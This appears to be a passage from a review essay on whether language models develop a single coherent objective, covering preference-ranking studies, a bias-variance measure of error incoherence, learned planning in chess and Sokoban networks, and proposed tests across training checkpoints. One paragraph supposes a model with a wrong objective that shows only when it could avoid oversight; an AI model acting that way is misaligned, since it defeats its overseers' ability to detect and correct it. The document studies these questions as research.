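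In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a single ranking could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should kill, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. If a single ranking with equal noise for every item explained the choices, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. Nearly all the models broke this rule more than chance could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

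The rule requires more than an absence of cycles. A model that chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time, breaks the rule without forming a cycle. So the violations are compatible with the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found.

The test also does not rule out the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0, with a variance of 10 for A and 0.1 for the others. The formula gives a 51 per cent chance of choosing A over B, 99 per cent for B over C and 64 per cent for A over C, although all three follow from a single ranking. But unequal variances cannot explain a true cycle. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive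 rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They next fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, which often predicted choices between new pairs better than a single ranking did. They summarised each mixture by the effective number of its weights. On the moral dilemmas, this was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.43 for OLMo 3 7B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for human answers. Gemma 4 31B had an effective number of 3.12 on jokes, so a model can appear to follow one ranking in one domain and several in another.

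A model's choices can fit several rankings without the model holding several values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of rankings of 4.86 on city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confused knowledge. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between items could produce similar patterns, and that nobody has independently confirmed the fitted rankings. The fitted rankings show only that the model chooses as if it had several rankings, not that it represents them internally.

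### Whether failures follow a pattern

A model that competently pursued the wrong objective should fail in much the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, who include Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic, tested how far this is true. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all its error comes from variance.

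Krogh and Vedelsby used the same split for ensembles, but here repeated answers from one model take the place of the ensemble's members. When the true value is 10, answers of 8 and 13 give an error-incoherence of 96 per cent, because nearly all of the error comes from scatter between the answers. Answers of 12 and 13 have the same total error but an error-incoherence of 4 per cent. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split based on the probabilities of the options.

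The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on tasks that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check this, they split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. Errors in the longer half were more incoherent, even though both halves had similar accuracy.

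However, longer reasoning does not always increase error-incoherence, which fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave them a larger reasoning budget. Answers that run long on their own may be ones where the reasoning has gone wrong, while a larger budget may give the model more chances to correct mistakes. Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence, because it lowered the variance without changing the bias.

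Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence can rise even when answers become less scattered, because it measures variance as a share of total error. If bias² falls from 6 to 2 and variance falls from 4 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

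Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser as it moved step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers had lower bias and lower variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The transformers seem to have learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

This experiment also shows that error-incoherence is limited evidence about a model's objectives. The transformers learned from an optimiser with a single fixed objective, yet their errors became more incoherent as they grew. A model that pursues one objective unreliably can therefore have a high incoherence score, and a model with many unrelated habits can have a low one if each habit produces its own repeatable mistake.

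Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is plausible for tasks like those they tested, where the training objective closely matched the intended one, but they expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. A test with known answers would also miss a wrong objective that affected behaviour only in rare situations, such as when the model could avoid oversight.

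### Why both results can hold

Mazeika and colleagues studied averages over repeated answers, while Hägele and colleagues studied how much individual answers vary around such averages. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 70 per cent of the time, and A over C 85 per cent of the time. Its average choices fit one ranking very well, but it still picks the lower-ranked option 15 to 30 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The utility model treats those choices as noise, and error-incoherence measures that noise.

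The tasks also differ in length. A forced choice requires a one-letter answer, but a software repair can take dozens of actions, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. In both studies, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still be bad at carrying out a long plan to reach the one it ranks highest.

### Search inside networks

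Interpretability researchers look for an optimiser inside the network instead of inferring one from behaviour, and they have found parts of one in game-playing programs. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a strong move without the search program it usually runs with. In the positions they examined, the network represented the best move two turns ahead, and disturbing that representation strongly affected its choice of the current move.

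In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They could read its planned routes from its activations, and changing those activations changed the route it took. The plans appeared during training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation before moving. Unlike the preference studies, this work follows one system as it learns.

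Both networks had only one game to play, so it's unsurprising that their planning served that game. A language model has many uses for planning, and a planner inside it might be active only for some of them. Even a planner that was always active might not set the model's aims. Several shards could use the same planner for different ends, just as drivers can use the same navigation app to reach different addresses they have chosen. To show that a planner governs a model, researchers would have to change the planner's target and find that behaviour changes accordingly in unrelated tasks.

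### What would count as convergence during training

None of the preference or error studies described here tracked a model's coherence across its training checkpoints. *Value Drifts* (2025) comes closest, since it tracks models' positions on value-laden questions through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set those positions, and preference optimisation with common datasets changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Datasets with a wider gap in values between preferred and rejected answers could override the positions set by fine-tuning. These results show when a model acquires particular values, but not whether those values merge into one objective.

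The utility method would provide evidence of convergence only if the model's answers to the same questions fit a single ranking better at later checkpoints, and rankings from separate domains merged into one. The ranking would also have to predict what the model does when its choices have consequences. A factual task, such as comparing city populations, would be a useful control. If the model's factual rankings became coherent at the same rate as its preferences, better understanding would be enough to explain both.

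With the bias and variance method, evidence for a single objective would require both a fall in error-incoherence and remaining errors that favour the same result across different tasks. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle and always makes the same mistake in algebra makes consistent errors, but those errors don't favour a common result. With interpretability, the evidence would have to show one search process influencing a growing range of behaviour, so that changing its target has wider effects at each later checkpoint.

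A consistent ranking could still come from many cooperating parts. Suppose one part of a model scores three plans for safety, giving them 3, 1 and 0, and another scores them for speed, giving them 1, 2 and 1. The totals are 4, 3 and 1. A model that picks the highest total will never produce a cycle of preferences, whatever the scores, even though neither part represents the combined objective. Similarly, attention heads with different roles add their outputs together, and training adjusts them all to lower a single loss.

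The two accounts make different predictions when the context changes which parts are active. If only the part for speed were active, the model would rank the second plan above the first. A model with a single objective should change its ranking only when it learns something new about the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that a language model told to answer as particular politicians produced very different utilities, with a correlation of only 0.13 between its versions of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. This result is also consistent with a single objective, because a model whose only objective was to follow instructions would do the same.

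A better test would change the context without giving the model instructions or new facts. The two equivalent descriptions of the voting dilemma nearly do this. The models' choices changed greatly between them, which suggests context-dependent tendencies rather than a single objective, unless the models misunderstood one of the descriptions. Repeating such a test at successive checkpoints would show whether context affects a model's choices less as it trains.
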